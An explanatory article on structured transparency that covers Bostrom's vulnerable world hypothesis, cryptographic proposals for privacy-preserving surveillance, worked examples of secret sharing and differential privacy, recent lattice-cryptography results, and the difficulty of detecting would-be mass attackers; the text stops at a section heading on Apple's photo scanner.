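# Structured Transparency: A Proposal for Oversight Without Mass Surveillance

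## What is the surveillance dilemma, and where did structured transparency come from?

Structured transparency is an approach to handling sensitive information that aims to let people use it for an agreed purpose and no other, by enforcing rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, in which the public learns how many votes each candidate won but nobody learns how any individual voted. Researchers from Oxford and OpenMined, a community that develops privacy software, set out a general framework for the idea in December 2020.

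Most proposed uses of structured transparency are modest, such as letting a hospital answer a researcher's question without handing over patient records. Using it for surveillance is far more ambitious. If technology one day lets ordinary individuals cause mass destruction, governments may have to watch everyone to stop a few, and a government that can watch everyone is itself dangerous. This choice between catastrophe and total surveillance is the surveillance dilemma. Structured transparency appeals to people who want a third option, a system that would detect someone preparing a massacre and reveal nothing else about anybody.

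### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The dilemma's best-known form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

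Bostrom illustrates a black ball with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", which rewrites nuclear history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on physics research would have led clever people to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer anyway. Police could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but they would have missed any that people had hidden.

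The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

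- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

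The apocalyptic residual pushes the argument towards surveillance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in 2019 meant more than 7,000 people. Threats of punishment do not deter them. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take several hundred, as with easy nukes, or just one. Suppose each power of ten is equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. The chance that the required number lies between the group's old and new sizes is then about 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and about 5 per cent if it spans six.

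The remaining option is to catch people before they act, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. It would require states to monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

The argument applies to only some black balls. Bostrom also considers technologies that tempt states to strike first, technologies that tempt millions of people to do a little damage each, and experiments that go wrong by accident. A government that knew everything about its citizens could still launch a first strike, so Bostrom looks to global governance for dangers of that kind. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

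### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive preventive policing with a sketch called the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings, and relays the feed to a monitoring station when it detects something suspicious. An officer there watches, listens and decides how to respond, such as by questioning the wearer over an audio link or sending a drone or a police unit. Wearers may remove the tag only in places where other sensors already cover them.

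Bostrom's cost figure for this sketch is a hypothetical rather than an estimate. If the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, or about US$1.1 trillion a year for the population of 2019. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price through savings on ordinary crime.

The Panopticon has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can redact faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. In one variant, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. These measures would give some protection against a voyeuristic or vindictive officer, but much less against whoever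 runs the system, because everyone's life still streams to somebody else's servers and the operator can turn off the blurring.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic regime survive a rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose itself on every aspect of life. Waiting to build it until a black ball appears is also risky, because construction would take many years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Building it early and leaving it mostly idle would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He says only that the hypothesis is an extra reason for stronger surveillance, one that debates on the subject have mostly left out.

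Bostrom himself then brings in structured transparency, a year before the paper that set out the framework. He suggests designing the system so that it can operate only with permission from several independent stakeholders, and so that each decision-maker sees only the information she legitimately needs. With enough cryptography and machine learning, he writes, there might be "no fundamental barrier" to surveillance that serves its official purpose very well and is still somewhat resistant to abuse. The passage is barely two paragraphs long, and Bostrom leaves open how likely success would be. An endnote lists ways the project could fail: someone might subvert it during development, design flaws might surface only after a period of normal operation, and even a flawless system might inspire imitations without the safeguards.

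### Surveillance that sees only the guilty

The hope for a technical solution in that passage was already several years old. In 2014 the Yale computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a way for investigators to find the records they want without exposing anyone else's, as the Benton Institute's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* (2014) reported. To identify a robber who has hit three banks, police traditionally collect the records of every phone near each bank, tens of thousands of people in all, and search for a number that appears all three times. A cryptographic protocol can find the overlap without revealing the other records, so the police learn only one or two names.

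That method needs a precise question. In *Safe crime detection*, a post on his personal blog, Andrew Trask (2017) wanted something closer to a detective's judgment. He proposed combining deep learning with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The resulting encrypted neural network would look for signs of crime or terrorism while hiding innocent people's data from the authorities and the detector's workings from criminals. Trask's prototype, which he ran on a spam dataset, showed that the cryptography could work, but spam is an easy test because examples are plentiful and one missed message does little harm.

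*Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (2020), by Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, works through a similar scheme for detecting messages that support the Islamic State. In this scenario, a government agency trains a simple statistical classifier using a dataset of about 37,000 labelled messages, encrypts the classifier and sends it to every citizen's device. The device runs it on each outgoing message and returns an encrypted score that only the agency can decrypt. A score above a chosen threshold serves as probable cause for a warrant to read the person's messages, and the agency takes no action on lower scores.

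The scheme has a major weakness, which Bowditch and colleagues point out. The agency could add a function that returns the message, and the device's owner would have no way of knowing. Bowditch and colleagues assume that the agency doesn't want to do this. Under that assumption, the encryption protects citizens from data breaches and nosy employees, but not from the agency.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and later one of Trask's co-authors, connected this technical work to the risk of catastrophe in a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people trying to do the most good they can. He argued that too much surveillance could lead to creeping authoritarianism, while too little could lead to disaster if some future weapon were like a nuclear bomb that could be built from household materials. He gave the example of a police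 officer facing a bag that may contain a bomb. The officer must either see everything in the bag or learn nothing about its contents. A bomb-sniffing dog removes this dilemma, because an officer who searches only when the dog barks learns almost nothing about people without bombs. The dog also makes the officer accountable, since bystanders can hear whether it barked.

Garfinkel suggested that software could do with data what the dog does. He cared about accountability as much as privacy, and pointed to cryptographic proofs that an agency could use to show it follows an approved procedure without publishing it for criminals to study.

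Heston (2019), in *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, presented the argument to readers in security studies. Companies would supply data and governments would supply detection methods to a jointly owned facility, which would release only a list of suspects. Heston thought the application could be "incontrovertibly good", which is hard to reconcile with a later warning in the same article that secrecy would do harm if the algorithm were biased or inaccurate. GovAI's *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* is less optimistic. It lists privacy-preserving surveillance among several speculative predictions, and calls it premature to expect any of the new techniques to transform society as much as earlier cryptography did.

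### Lumpy information

Garfinkel has also tried to explain why institutions know so much about people. He distinguishes social privacy, which people lose when family, neighbours or colleagues learn things about them, from institutional privacy, which they lose to governments and companies. Over the past two centuries, technology has mostly improved social privacy, while institutional privacy has declined steeply. Families in pre-industrial villages often slept in one room, and anyone with an embarrassing question had to ask another person. Today people can ask a search engine without their neighbours finding out, but the search company learns what they asked.

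Part of the decline comes from abuse of power, but Garfinkel argues that much of it comes from "lumpy information", which means that an institution often has to gain access to many facts to learn the one it needs to provide a service. In the simplest case, someone who searches a backpack for a bomb can also see everything else in it. Similarly, a phone company needs to know where to route a call, but the resulting log may be enough to infer that someone is having an affair or undergoing chemotherapy. Institutions with bad intentions can also use lumpiness as cover by plausibly claiming that they need all the information.

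If software could break up these lumps of information, that excuse would no longer hold. Garfinkel calls this outlook "privacy optimism", though he heavily qualifies it. The technique he finds most promising, secure multiparty computation, lets several parties process data together without any of them seeing it, provided that at least one follows the rules. Estonian researchers have used it to study whether students who take jobs are less likely to graduate, without merging tax and education records. But Garfinkel judged such methods wildly impractical for most purposes, and he expected AI to keep eroding institutional privacy in the near term.

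### The paper and its two versions

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe brought these strands together in December 2020 in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, which described the general problem and a vocabulary for it. They credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, and say the paper grew out of more than two years of research and conversation. That probably explains how Bostrom could use the term in 2019, since his acknowledgements thank Drexler, Dafoe and Garfinkel.

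Trask and colleagues use "contextual integrity", a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to define which uses of information are proper. The theory holds that people care less about keeping facts secret than about whether the facts are shared in ways that suit the setting. For example, a patient willingly tells a doctor about an illness but would feel wronged if an employer learned of it. They note that communities will disagree about what is proper, and limit the rest of the paper to the means of ensuring that information is used properly. Their main tools are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people use data while limiting what anyone learns from it. These include homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation, and differential privacy. Differential privacy typically adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can infer much about a single person.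 Trask and colleagues group the tools under five components, from input privacy to flow governance.

The 2020 paper does not mention Bostrom or the vulnerable world hypothesis in its text or reference list. Privacy-preserving surveillance comes up only in passing, as an example of a design problem with both technical and institutional parts. The main illustrations are open research, household energy data and credit scoring. The authors almost certainly knew about the larger debate, since they thank the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. But they do not argue that structured transparency could stop one person from destroying cities, and it would be a mistake to cite the paper for that claim. That suggestion came from Bostrom, and later from Drexler in a 2024 essay and Michael Nielsen in a set of notes.

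A March 2024 revision added Teddy Collins, Eric Drexler, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, bringing the number of authors to nine. The abstract of the revised *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* does describe a dilemma, but one facing would-be collaborators. It stems from the "copy problem": once people share information, they can no longer control what others do with it. The abstract describes this problem as unsolvable and focuses on easing the related problems that make it worse.

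## How does the framework work?

### The problems with sharing

When people share information, they lose control of it. This is the copy problem, and it underlies most of the other problems. Laws and contracts may punish misuse, but they don't physically prevent it, so people who hold sensitive data have to weigh the benefits of sharing it against everything the recipient might do with it.

The bundling problem, which Garfinkel calls lumpy information, arises when someone can't share one fact without revealing others. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence. A doorman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to come in, but the licence also shows everything else printed on it. The customer can't cut out the date of birth and present that alone, because the doorman trusts the date only as part of the whole card. Surveillance video has the same problem. Police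 may want to know whether a suspect was in a certain place, but the footage also shows them a lot of unrelated information.

People often deal with both problems by appointing a trusted third party, but this creates the recursive oversight problem. A tax auditor, for example, has to examine a company's cash flows in detail to check for fraud. The auditor could misuse this information, so somebody has to oversee the auditor, and that person needs access too.

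The 2024 abstract makes the copy problem central, renames recursive oversight "recursive enforcement", and adds an "edit problem". Bluemke, Collins and colleagues had already defined the edit problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023). Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. The 2020 paper offered tools against tampering but did not include tampering in its list of problems.

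### The five components

A sealed envelope lets a postal service carry a letter without reading it. Information is harder to control when someone has to do more than carry it. A translator has to read the document, and a statistician who wants a total normally has to collect the figures. Trask and colleagues break the task of controlling an information flow into five components.

| Component | What it guarantees | Main tools |
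|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process data without seeing it | Secure multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption, secure enclaves |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back from it to the data | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the data came from, or that it has a stated property | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
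| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed computation was the one carried out | Zero-knowledge proofs and other checks on encrypted computation |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a legitimate stake has a guarantee about who can authorise or change the flow | Shared keys, secure multiparty computation |

Not every information flow needs all five components. For household energy data, Trask and colleagues think the verification components are probably unnecessary, because nobody has a reason to falsify the data. That assumption would fail if a household's bill depended on the figures it reported.

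### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare infection they have in total. Hospital A has 12, Hospital B has 30 and Hospital C has 7, and none wants to disclose its count. They can find the total using additive secret sharing, a simple form of secure multiparty computation. *Structured Transparency*, a set of course notes from OpenMined, explains the method with a similar example.

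The hospitals do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each hospital splits its count into three shares by picking two random numbers from 0 to 99 and choosing a third so that the three add up to the count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
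| A's count | 45 | 83 | 84 | 12 |
| B's count | 61 | 20 | 49 | 30 |
| C's count | 90 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| **Total** | 96 | 8 | 45 | 49 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers are 96, 8 and 45, which add up to 149, or 49 modulo 100. That is the correct total. (The method works only if the true total is below 100, so real systems use a much larger modulus.)

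Someone who sees only two of A's shares, 45 and 83, cannot rule out any count from 0 to 99, because the missing share could have any value.

Homomorphic encryption is another way to compute the same total. Each hospital would encrypt its count and send it to a cloud server, which would add the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The total would also be encrypted, and only the holder of the private key could decrypt it. Cryptographers could not run arbitrary programs on encrypted data until 2009. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, is a hardware solution. The hospitals would send it encrypted counts, and it would decrypt them, add them and release only the total, while hiding its contents even from the machine's owner.

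### What the total gives away

A and B can work out C's count if they cooperate, even though no hospital has shown its count to anyone. They add their own counts to get 42, subtract that from the total of 49, and learn that C has 7 patients. All three methods of input privacy have this weakness, because the result itself reveals the information. OpenMined describes a cruder version in which the organiser of a survey invents every answer except one, then subtracts the invented answers from the total to find the real one.

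To apply differential privacy, the hospitals add a random number to the total before anyone sees it. This number is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the distribution is the largest change one person could make to the total, divided by a number called epsilon. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so an epsilon of 0.5 requires a scale of 2. With that setting, adding or removing a patient changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The published total will be within 6 of the true one about 95 per cent of the time.

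This protects individual patients but not Hospital C's count. Suppose the published total is 51. A and B subtract 42 and get 9. They learn very little about whether a particular person is C's patient, but they can be fairly sure that C has between 3 and 15 patients. To hide the whole count, the hospitals would have to base the noise on the largest count C might report. If that were 30, the same epsilon would require a scale of 60, and the average error would be larger than the total they were trying to learn.

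The hospitals also have to generate the noise jointly inside the computation, since anyone who knew the random number could subtract it. Repeated answers weaken the protection, because someone who receives the same total four times with fresh noise can average the results to reduce the noise. If each answer has an epsilon of 0.5, the four add up to 2, and one patient's record can then change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of up to about 7.4. Data holders therefore set a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total epsilon, and stop answering when it runs out.

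OpenMined points out that budgets add up across institutions too, so a patient whose records are in two hospitals that each allow an epsilon of 20 has a combined epsilon of 40. Even 20 is a very weak guarantee, since e^20 is about 485 million. Data that is already public can also help identify people. When Netflix released film ratings without usernames, researchers identified some users by comparing the ratings with those on the film website IMDb.

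### False counts and wrong sums

Suppose Hospital C reports 27 patients instead of 7, perhaps to attract funding. The total is then 69, and nothing in the shares looks unusual. A digital signature would prove that the number came from C and that nobody changed it on the way, but C can still sign a false number.

The others need evidence from someone besides C. The laboratory that tests the patients could sign each positive result. C could then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The proof would show that C's shares add up to the number of different signed results C holds. If C held 7 results, it could not prove a total of 27. It could still leave some out and report 5, unless the laboratory also signed a total. The proof would also be only as reliable as the laboratory's testing.

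The same approach separates proof of age from the other information on a driver's licence. The licensing authority signs the customer's date of birth, and the customer uses the signed date to prove to the doorman that they are old enough, without revealing the date itself, their name or their address.

Even if every count is honest, somebody may get the sum wrong. If B announces 18 instead of 8, the total becomes 59, and the others can't tell from the total alone that it is wrong. Output verification lets them detect such errors. B could attach a zero-knowledge proof that it added its shares correctly, or the hospitals could use a protocol with check values that reveal when someone has altered a share. An enclave can sign a statement of which program it ran.

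Trask and colleagues see output verification, combined with input privacy, as the answer to the problem of recursive oversight. A tax auditor could run agreed tests for fraud on encrypted accounts, receive proof that the tests ran correctly, and learn only the results. Small organisations could then audit information that nobody would trust them to hold. However, the auditor would miss any kind of fraud the tests weren't designed to detect, which someone reading the accounts might notice.

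### Who can ask a new question?

A researcher who has seen the exact total of 49 now asks for the total for A and B alone. The answer to this seemingly harmless request is 42, and subtracting it from 49 reveals C's count, 7.

Flow governance determines whether the researcher gets that answer. The hospitals still hold their old shares, so they could compute it by announcing 6, 3 and 33, but C has to supply the 33 and can refuse. Homomorphic encryption allows a similar veto if the parties split the private key so that nobody can decrypt a result alone. Designers have to choose how many parties must agree. Requiring all three means that one lost key or unwilling hospital can block everything, while requiring only two lets two collude against the third.

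The veto has limits. C can't stop A and B from telling the researcher their own counts, because A and B already know those counts and the copy problem applies to them too. Patients in this example have no veto, although the records are about them. Trask and colleagues suggest sharing control with outsiders, such as consumer groups for energy data and, for medical research, groups that safeguard vulnerable people.

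### Speed and security

Adding shares takes almost no effort, but multiplying them requires the parties to exchange more messages, so complex calculations need a fast network. Homomorphic encryption needs less communication but far more computing power. This is partly because each operation increases the random error in the encrypted data, and the computer may have to run a computationally intensive step to reduce it.

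Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that homomorphic encryption required heavy computation even for relatively simple tasks, and that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. Bluemke and colleagues repeated both judgements in 2023. OpenMined is more optimistic and describes sorting and some important machine-learning algorithms as efficient on encrypted data. These views are compatible, since a calculation can finish in an acceptable time and still require much more computation than it would on unencrypted data.

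Enclaves are much faster because the processor works on decrypted data. However, they offer weaker protection against someone who controls the machine, since researchers have published physical attacks on them.

The security of homomorphic encryption is a mathematical question that became more open in 2026. Smart explains in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that modern schemes generally rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Anyone with enough linear equations can solve for the unknowns using school algebra. But if every equation is wrong by a small random amount, this becomes extremely hard as the number of unknowns grows. Mathematicians can restate the problem as a search for a particular point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. To save time and space, many practical schemes use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns. Ryan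 (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored those patterns.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that exploits them. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size *n*, the running time is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but much more slowly than the exponential running time cryptographers had counted on. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured versions of LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later addition that the computation required also rises steeply with the number of blocks.

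The attack is far from practical. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of two US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Some CIRG members saw the results before publication. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices. CIRG does mention separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and run in slightly less than exponential time.

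CIRG's estimates do not cover homomorphic encryption and can't simply be carried over to it. The two standards keep the block size at 256 and add blocks for more security, whereas the new attack gains its advantage as blocks get larger. A homomorphic scheme with much larger blocks could therefore be more exposed. *The Paper*, a thread on a forum for users of the encryption library OpenFHE, noted that several popular homomorphic schemes choose their parameters differently from the standards. The thread concerned an earlier claimed attack that turned out to be flawed, but the point about parameters still holds.

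None of this suggests that anyone can read homomorphically encrypted data today. The concern is greater for medical records, which may have to stay secret for decades, because an attacker could store the encrypted files and wait for better methods. Unstructured lattices are a possible fallback, but they are less efficient, which is a serious drawback for a technique that is already slow. The hospitals' secret sharing does not depend on lattices. If a share is missing, no computer can recover the count, however powerful it is. The hospitals would still need ordinary encryption to send the shares to one another.

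Signatures can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. CIRG recommends building systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme.

### When actions reveal the answer

Even perfect cryptography can't hide the information revealed when someone has to act in the physical world, a limit Trask and colleagues discuss in an appendix. A computer can translate an encrypted document without anyone reading it, but a taxi driver has to know where to pick up the passenger.

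Trask and colleagues' main example is an app that refuses people with COVID-19 entry to sensitive places such as nursing homes. Early in the pandemic, people assaulted others they believed were infected, so a public refusal could be dangerous. Trask and colleagues, who say they are not endorsing such apps, suggest making 90 per cent of refusals false. Anyone refused goes back to their car and runs the app again, and onlookers know that most refusals are false.

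To provide this deniability, the app must refuse many healthy visitors. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 visitors are infected and the app refuses all 100 of them. For 90 per cent of refusals to be false, it must also refuse 900 of the 9,900 healthy visitors, or about 9 per cent. An onlooker who sees a refusal can then infer a 10 per cent chance of infection, which is still ten times the chance for a random visitor.

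The second attempt reveals more about who is infected. If the app makes a fresh random choice, it will refuse about 82 of those 900 healthy people again, along with all 100 infected ones. Someone refused twice therefore has about a 55 per cent chance of being infected. Although onlookers can't see the phone in the car, they can notice who never comes back to the entrance. The app could avoid this by always repeating its first answer, but then it would shut out all 900 healthy people for good.

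### Ideal for whom?

The tools only enforce an information flow, so they can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Trask and colleagues give the example of a malicious company that trains an algorithm on encrypted records of people's online activity, uses differential privacy to protect each individual, and then manipulates them with what it has learned. The system could have excellent input and output privacy and still harm the people whose data it uses. They write that one must always ask "ideal for whom?", because a system's designers may have quite different goals from its users.

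*Structured Transparency* also warns that some of these tools could reduce accountability, making problems such as money laundering and algorithmic discrimination harder to address. Flow governance helps only if the people who might be harmed share control.

The hospitals' total could raise the same difficulty. Differential privacy limits what the total reveals about each patient, but not what others do with the total. If insurers respond by raising premiums across the region, patients will pay more whether or not the hospitals counted them.

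## Could it detect catastrophic threats without mass surveillance?

A detector that exposes people preparing a massacre and reveals nothing about anyone else would have to meet four conditions:

1. Preparations for mass destruction leave traces in data that the detector can reach.
2. A machine can recognise those traces without people seeing the rest of the data.
3. Society can fix the machine's rules and check that it follows them.
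4. Those who control the machine can't quietly change the rules.

Privacy-enhancing technologies can hide data during processing and help outsiders check the rules. They can't make a plot visible or a detector accurate.

### Two proposals

Drexler's 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia* sketches a design in which AI systems would work inside a sealed environment with access to rich sources of data. They could follow any clue but report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask only a limited number of questions, each about a particular case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat would unlock broader information, much as a subpoena does, and the results would go to people who can act on them.

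Much of the protection against mass surveillance comes from the limit on questions, or "query budget". An agency that may ask 1,000 questions a year can't go through the lives of 100 million people, even if it wants to. Drexler would also require several key-holders to approve sensitive steps, and would let overseers withdraw access after abuse. The AI inside the seal still reads everything, and the design limits only what comes out. Drexler warns that larger systems will have more ways to fail and more points to attack.

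In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a direct response to Bostrom, Nielsen (2023) asks whether a surveillance regime could guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while suppressing catastrophic risks. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance", a play on "provably safe AI", which he thinks would work only if good actors built the AI. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere.

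Nielsen is hopeful mainly because so few people have tried. Most surveillance regimes have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German, yet seems to have done little harm with that knowledge. This is weak evidence, because Apple can't imprison anyone. Nielsen offers no design, and he suspects there are other ways out of the dilemma.

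Bostrom and Drexler use the term "structured transparency", but Nielsen doesn't, and much of the relevant research has other names. Cryptographers write about "accountable surveillance", and one legal scholar writes about "filtered dragnets".

### Would a plot leave traces?

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says that how feasible it is to prevent an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that should stay legal. All three factors make attacks with real nuclear weapons relatively easy to prevent. These weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments can monitor those materials instead of everybody. Attacks with Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", made from batteries, metal and glass, would be almost impossible to prevent because nearly everyone owns those materials.

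Many successful searches avoid this problem because they start after a crime. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), the legal scholar Jane Bambauer describes digital searches, such as DNA matching, that show police a person's data only when it matches the details of an offence. Bambauer defines these searches partly by the fact that they begin with a crime and look for the person responsible. A system for detecting future massacres would have to start with the whole population and look for a crime that nobody has committed yet.

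The detector would also have few examples to learn from, and none for a weapon nobody has used. A description precise enough to detect such a weapon might also help someone build it. Keeping the detector secret would reduce that danger, but then the public couldn't inspect its rules. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same conflict in systems that scan people's phones for illegal material. If publishing the target material is illegal and someone could extract it from the detector, the detector must stay secret too, which makes it very hard for outsiders to tell what the system is looking for.

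### One plotter in a million

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 100 plotters, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and fairly generous for such a hard task. The detector would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter.

For privacy, this is far better than the High-tech Panopticon, because 99.9 per cent of people attract no attention. But an alarm that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can't justify an arrest, and it is hardly the substantial evidence that Drexler's design requires. It would be more reasonable to run a second automated test before any person sees the data. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, far fewer alarms will be false.

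| | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | About 100,000 | 1 |
| Two independent tests | 98 | About 100 | 2 |

About half the people who fail both tests are plotters, which might persuade a judge to authorise a search. But that figure assumes the tests make independent errors, and whatever caused the first to flag a vaccine researcher or a thriller writer would probably trigger the second as well. Abelson and colleagues note that Europol, the EU's police agency, scans text for some 5,000 words related to drugs and guns. They expect that applying such a list to everyone's messages would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers. They also expect more errors for speakers of minority languages, because the developers would have less innocent text to train on.

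The calculation covers one round of screening. If the detector ran every day and its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would affect fewer people but be worse for each of them.

The missed plotter is a bigger problem if one person can end civilization. If each of the 100 plotters independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63 per cent. To get that chance below 1 per cent, the detector would have to catch about 99.99 per cent of plotters. Making a detector more sensitive usually means flagging more innocent people.

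The same detector would do much better against a plot that needs ten people, since catching any one of them could expose the rest. It is weakest against a lone attacker, the case that makes Bostrom's argument for surveillance so strong.

Plotters would also try to evade the detector. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid 99.9 per cent of the images they tested from a scanner by making nearly imperceptible changes. Drexler's sealed environment would help because attackers couldn't take the detector apart on their own phones. But other researchers have fooled image scanners on remote servers using a limited number of queries.

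### One phone among 150,000

Cryptographers have made more progress on control than on prediction. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, return to the bank-robbery case that inspired their earlier work. The FBI had obtained three sets of records covering about 150,000 phones. Only one phone appeared in all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. Because there was no accountability procedure, outsiders couldn't tell whether the FBI kept the bystanders' numbers.

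Under the protocol, several government agencies each hold a key, and a repository stores the phone records encrypted with all of those keys. This encryption is randomised, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears. Each agency in turn replaces its own layer of encryption with a temporary one that encrypts identical numbers identically. The agencies can then see which encrypted numbers appear in all three sets without knowing whose they are. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise, they decrypt only the matches.

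Speed is not a serious obstacle. With 150,000 records on three servers, the protocol took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for the version in the original 2014 paper, *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*. A related protocol follows a suspect's phone contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three steps out reaches about 27,000 people, but their identities stay encrypted until the agencies find a match with another set of records.

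Segal and colleagues also propose a rule for governments. Any procedure that uses private information about people who aren't targets must be public and unclassified, so that citizens can read it and challenge it. Agencies may still keep the details of an investigation secret. This rule works well for a question like "which phone was near all three banks?", because a robber who knows the method learns little more than to leave his phone at home. A public description of how to recognise bioterrorists would help them much more in avoiding detection. Garfinkel suggested that agencies could prove they had followed an approved but secret procedure. That could help, but someone would still have to judge whether the procedure was any good.

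All the key-holders in this protocol are government agencies, and together they could decrypt everyone's records. Other designs include outsiders. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes a proposal by Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler for unlocking phones, in which custodians such as courts and nonprofit groups must approve a request. Police would then have to find randomly chosen citizens and get physical access to their devices. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler concede that this wouldn't stop a government that secretly coerced all the custodians or routinely silenced the citizens.

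This work is also far from a catastrophe detector. Segal and colleagues deal with records that companies already hold, and explicitly do not support backdoors into personal devices. A system to detect lone attackers would probably need much more information about people's private lives.

### Apple's photo scanner

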